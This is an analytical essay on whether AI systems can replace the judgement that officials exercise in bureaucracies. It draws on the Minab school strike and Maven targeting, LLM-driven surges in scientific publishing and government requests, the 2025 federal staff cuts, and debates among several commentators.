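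The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor, so everything known about them comes from officials talking to reporters. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the initial investigation pointed to the US military and that the cause was probably an error on the target list. Bloomberg published a fuller account in September. According to Chennamkulath's (2026) summary of that account in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, some analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but the information never reached the main targeting database.

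EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports further findings by Bloomberg that Maven included the site among its recommended targets and that some staff at US Central Command trusted the recommendations too much. The software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile but is consistent with an error in the target list.

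The reports of over-reliance support Baker, who was writing six months before Bloomberg's account. People trusted a recommendation that looked like all the others, and they had less time to question it. This kind of trust is older than Maven. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the ship's combat system labelled it a fighter jet. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it.

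The reports fit less well with the idea that automation destroys unwritten knowledge, because the information that would have saved the school was on a public website. An analyst had also written a note about changes at the site years before, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder cites, but people missed it and the military's systems didn't exchange data.

### Whether a machine would have caught it

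Albergotti draws the opposite conclusion to Baker, that people made an error AI would be unlikely to make. The compound was probably a "deliberate" target, one that staff choose in advance. Central Command's list of these targets goes back decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers check the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. The procedure is slow and involves many people, yet the wrong entry went uncorrected for about ten years. People also misidentify targets without Maven. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

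An automated check would have taken little effort. For each target, an AI agent could search maps and business listings for schools and clinics at the coordinates, then compare new satellite images with old ones. It could do this for a thousand targets at once, so a fast campaign can still be careful. The design of the check would matter, however. *Did AI Misidentify the Minab School?* (Sukhareva, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude, working from satellite imagery, identified the school as a primary target. The images alone could mislead a model in March 2026, and a web search would have helped more.

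This counts against the strong reading of Baker's argument. *Kill Chain* gives the task of noticing that a category no longer fits to "someone inside the process", but a program could have done it at Minab. The weak reading still holds, because someone has to ask for the program and act on its warning. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so don't get them. The analyst's note didn't stop the strike, and an automated alert could easily have failed too, especially if it was one of several hundred that morning.

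Baker argues that the phrase "AI error" makes the strike sound like something a better algorithm would have prevented. Some people decided to shorten the kill chain and to treat deliberation as delay, and others decided to start the war. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, calling the strike an AI problem gives them "a place to hide". IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) is a good example, since its headline focuses on AI but its text lists outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff.

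The reply also counts against Albergotti, who blames the analysts who compiled the lists rather than the officials who set the pace. But it concerns responsibility and doesn't settle whether an automated search would have saved the children. Baker could accept that it would have and still ask who decided not to build one.

Crootof does name the people responsible, which raises a problem for premise 4. In 2022 the Pentagon published a plan for reducing civilian harm, partly by using AI tools, and then hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it scrapped the policies and eliminated the jobs. The job titles and published policy had made these people's judgement visible, so nobody could have mistaken it for clerical delay. Baker describes organisations removing judgement by mistake, but the officials who closed these offices presumably knew what the offices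 were for and wanted less of it.

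## What happens when language models enter an institution

Premise 5 holds that an AI system that replaces staff reproduces the procedure without the capacity. Baker's essay *Context Widows* is a better test of this than the Minab strike because it discusses LLMs directly. The essay dates from 2025 or 2026, since Baker cites a 2025 article in it. However, the essay is about science, and the people in it use language models but are not replaced by them.

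### What science was already optimising

In Artificial Bureaucracy, Baker asks whether LLMs can be useful in the processes by which scientists make, check and spread knowledge. The answer depends on "what program was already running when they arrived". He refuses to argue about whether LLMs can "do science", because the boosters who say yes and the sceptics who say no both put the technology at the centre.

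Baker traces that program to the 1960s, when scientists were publishing far more than anyone could read. Eugene Garfield's Institute for Scientific Information built tools that tracked who cited whom, so that researchers could find the important papers. Universities then started using citation counts to decide whom to hire and promote. The counts treat every citation as an endorsement of the work cited, although historians often cite a document only so that readers can check a claim.

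The sociologist Robert Merton described this kind of drift in 1940 as goal displacement, in which a means turns into an end. At a conference in 1974, he told Garfield that he wanted "to get on the record the problem of goal displacement" in citation analysis. But he also sat on the company's board of advisers, and he assured Garfield that mass use of citations in promotions was "not in the cards". Baker asks how Merton could miss a case of his own theory, and answers with the anthropologist Mary Douglas's idea that institutions supply the categories their members think in. That seems a little unfair to Merton, who saw the problem and said so, but wrongly predicted how widely citations would be used in promotions.

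Baker thinks this story calls for a different diagnosis from Goodhart's law, which many people would apply to it. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a city funds its museum according to visitor numbers, and the museum closes its study collection to make room for a dinosaur ride. Someone applying Goodhart's law would conclude that visitor numbers no longer show how good the museum is, and would look for a better measure. Merton would ask how the museum itself has changed, since its curators may by now believe that their job is to attract crowds.

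According to Baker, reformers of science have spent two decades introducing new indicators and rules about registering studies in advance, without changing the organisation that needs those indicators. The distinction between improving indicators and changing the organisation is useful but hard to maintain in practice. Baker offers no programme of reform, and the essay ends with a hope that people will "change what gets measured", which sounds a lot like looking for a better indicator, or free science from measurement altogether.

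### Intensifiers

Baker says LLMs arrived in science as "intensifiers". Hiring committees spend twelve minutes on a candidate's file and reward a long list of papers, so researchers use the models to write more papers.

Baker's main evidence is the publisher Hindawi, which in 2023 retracted more than 8,000 articles linked to compromised peer review and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. Its parent company, Wiley, later dropped the brand. These retractions have very little to do with LLMs, since Wiley had paused Hindawi's special issues, the source of much of the trouble, in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Baker more or less concedes this, writing that such cases "are not, primarily, stories about artificial intelligence". They are good evidence that publishing rewarded volume before LLMs, but not that LLMs made the problem worse. Baker's other example is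 a 2024 paper with absurd AI-generated pictures of a rat. The journal retracted it within 72 hours.

The evidence of intensification is better in government. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases from 11 jurisdictions in which requests to a public service surged, mostly because people could now easily generate the text with an LLM. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. The cause isn't always clear. When Schmitz and colleagues plotted the volumes for 12 services, only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT.

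Baker's mechanism doesn't quite fit these cases, because the claimants aren't chasing a metric. Some probably have a good claim and would once have given up on the forms. But the surges do reveal something the written procedure left out. An appeals system formally open to everyone may have coped only because appealing was tedious.

### "Context" as buffer size

The essay's title puns on an LLM's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, and a typesetter's widow, a line stranded at the top of a page away from the rest of its paragraph. Baker calls the technical term a telling reduction because it treats context as "buffer size, not a history, a situation, or a scene". His main target is the debate about LLMs, in which people discuss the models and ignore the institutions, though it's easy to read the remark as a claim about the technology, that a model has some text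 but none of the history of how the office got to this point.

Agents that keep notes and search files have weakened that claim. In *The marionette theater of AI*, Underwood describes "stateful" agents on social media that make plans, decide to remember people and then write notes about them. He compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, and like him they sometimes fail to write the note. An agent in a planning office could keep a note on every odd application and consult ten years of notes before deciding the next one. Those notes would be a history in the ordinary sense, and they would remain when staff retired. Farrell and Shalizi, who are sceptical about most claims for AI in government, accept that LLMs could do a remarkable amount to connect what a large organisation knows, such as papers in a Nebraska field office and statistics gathered in Florida,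 once someone has made it all machine-readable.

An agent would still depend on what the office had recorded, as at the IRS. A planning officer may remember an angry phone call and realise six years later why it mattered. An agent could do this only if the office had kept a recording of the call.

What Baker calls "situation" is harder to deal with. The officer's situation includes knowing which engineer to ring about a retaining wall and having the engineer return the call. More memory won't give an AI agent that standing, although a manager might be able to give it.

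### The federal cuts of 2025

*Context Widows* does not cover civilian government, and Baker's launch post came out two years before the Trump administration's staff cuts. Other people have applied this kind of argument to those cuts.

Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) reports that the federal workforce shrank by about 250,000. *What DOGE taught us about AI and federal workers*, a Nextgov commentary by Kristen Cordell and Adrian Brown, reports more than 270,000 departures through layoffs, forced resignations and buyouts. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) lost 97% of its staff within weeks.

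The administration promoted AI over the same months. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to speed up their use of it. In August, while employees were still signing resignation agreements, the government licensed ChatGPT to every agency for a dollar. According to Cordell and Brown, the State Department recast AI as the way to get the results USAID's experts used to deliver. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI by 13 April 2026, 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot. This kind of count would have worried Merton, because agencies under orders to use more AI have a reason to list everything they can.

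All this is a poor test of premise 5, although it looks like an example of it. Cordell, who worked at the State Department until August 2025, and Brown call the cuts "political, not technological", and the dollar licence came months after USAID had lost its staff. Nobody gave an HIV programme to a chatbot and compared the results. The belief that AI could replace staff did play some part. Farrell and Shalizi report that soon after the 2024 election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the posts anyway.

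Brookings found that DOGE may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI. Many of the specialists agencies hired after a 2023 order from President Biden were still on probation in February 2025, which made them easy to dismiss. The administration also abolished 18F, a small team that built digital services for other agencies. Employees who saw AI as a threat to their jobs had reason to delay or quietly block trials.

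This is a better example of premise 4 than the Pentagon's closure of its civilian-harm offices. An administration that wanted more AI dismissed people who could have delivered it, apparently because their contracts were the easiest to end. However, their skills weren't tacit, because the job advertisements listed them.

Neither commentary measures whether services got better or worse. A proper test would compare figures for errors, appeals and unusual cases from before and after an office gave a stable caseload to AI agents. Even a bad result under DOGE would be consistent with the weak reading of Baker's argument and would lend little support to the strong one. In *AI in Government*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) think the public should distrust any executive's use of AI under such conditions, but they add that the technology is separable from the people who use it and that good uses are achievable.

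### Allies and opponents

Farrell and Shalizi deny that AI will bring a post-human bureaucracy. They are answering Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), who consider how human-level AI could automate discretionary decisions inside agencies. They object in particular to the paper's picture of a single vast system that could carry out every task an agency has. On this point Bullock and colleagues deny premise 5, but they also warn that the same technology could push a society towards a "despotic Leviathan" of surveillance and control.

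One of Farrell and Shalizi's reasons resembles Anastasopoulos's worry about atypical cases, but they add that a model may give no sign that a case is beyond its abilities. This is an empirical claim about models that keep changing, and the studies they cite on unusual cases date from 2019 and 2024, before today's agents. The claim also requires comparing models with clerks, who see few rare cases themselves.

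Their other reason, which holds however good the models are, is that agencies have to choose between goals that share no common scale. The Work Projects Administration, which ran job schemes during the Depression, had to weigh stimulating the economy against immediate help for the unemployed. No calculation gives the right mix, so officials at every level settle it by bargaining and adjusting to one another. Farrell and Shalizi therefore accept premises 1 and 3, but they see politics in much of what lies behind the formal procedure, while Baker sees judgement. I think this shows that somebody needs the authority to choose, but not that people must do all the work leading up to the choice. An AI system could draft the options.

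Farrell adds in Programmable Mutter that people lump together two groups of reformers. DOGE's supporters want officials to respond to the people at the top, and see AI as a way to overcome inertia and resistance lower down. The other group wants officials to have more freedom to do what is obviously needed. Baker's premises are an objection to the first group, and they come close to describing what the second group wants.

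Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins, is more hopeful. He defines bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale", and expects advanced AI to improve all four. He rejects premise 5 because he thinks AI would add capacity. He also thinks premise 3 need not stay true, because AI could help outsiders scrutinise how an agency reasons.

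Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replies that this assumes an agency displays the reasoning it actually used. Broughel, an economist who has worked at free-market think tanks, thinks the public processes are largely formalities and that officials mostly make their decisions elsewhere. This returns to premise 3 and creates a difficulty for Baker, because if the procedure hides officials' incentives rather than their wisdom, automating it might lose nothing worth keeping.

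Baker's example is the American system of public comments on proposed regulations. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, so officials could infer that the sender had something at stake and probably knew the subject. If AI makes such comments effortless, officials may discount them all, and then the people who know the subject will stop writing. George Akerlof described the same process in the market for used cars, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer less for every car, and the owners of good ones withdraw.

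As with Hindawi, the weakness is older than LLMs. New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fabricated. Officials could use AI to check what each comment claims instead of relying on its polish. Broughel's main question is whether they would want to. Caputo answers that Congress, the courts and the public could use AI to examine agencies' decisions directly, though he grants that this probably requires changes in the law.

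Broughel's fear of "better-looking justifications rather than better decisions" is close to what Baker says about science. Lewis (2026) similarly argues in *AI in government* that AI risks amplifying the existing inefficiencies of agencies that lack sound ways of operating. None of the three arguments depends on the models being incapable.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) would keep people involved for nearly the opposite reason. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that states have served human interests only because they needed people to run them. On this view, the danger comes when premise 5 is false, because a government that can work well without its people has less reason to look after them.

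### Three questions before automating a post

In March 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. That week his technology secretary said that the number of civil servants would fall. Monge (2026), in *Government is a messy job*, points out that Starmer was talking about tasks and the technology secretary about jobs, and that a government job also involves arbitrating between interests and answering for the result.

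Baker's remark in *Kill Chain* about interpreting rules and noticing exceptions implies a checklist for managers, though he doesn't offer one. Before cutting a job, they should know who will interpret the rules, who will notice exceptions and who can stop the process.

Suppose a council gives free bus passes to children who live more than three miles from school by the shortest walking route, and one officer handles the applications. The officer has to decide whether an unlit towpath counts as a walking route. An AI agent could apply either answer more consistently than the officer does, but somebody has to pick one and defend it to parents at an appeal. Then a flood closes a footbridge, and forty children who lived 2.8 miles away now have to walk four miles. An agent might spot this before the officer would, but only if somebody has connected it to the road-closure notices.

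The refusal letters go out in a batch every Thursday, and the officer can ring the post room to have them held. An agent can send a warning, but the letters will still go out unless someone has given it the power to hold them. Granting that power is technically easy, but it is harder to decide whether anyone should be able to stop a process that the people in charge want to continue. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) regards officials who delay, leak and refuse to cooperate as a quiet safeguard of democracy, while DOGE's supporters would call them the problem. The council could start by asking the officer how often they held the bus pass letters last year, and why.
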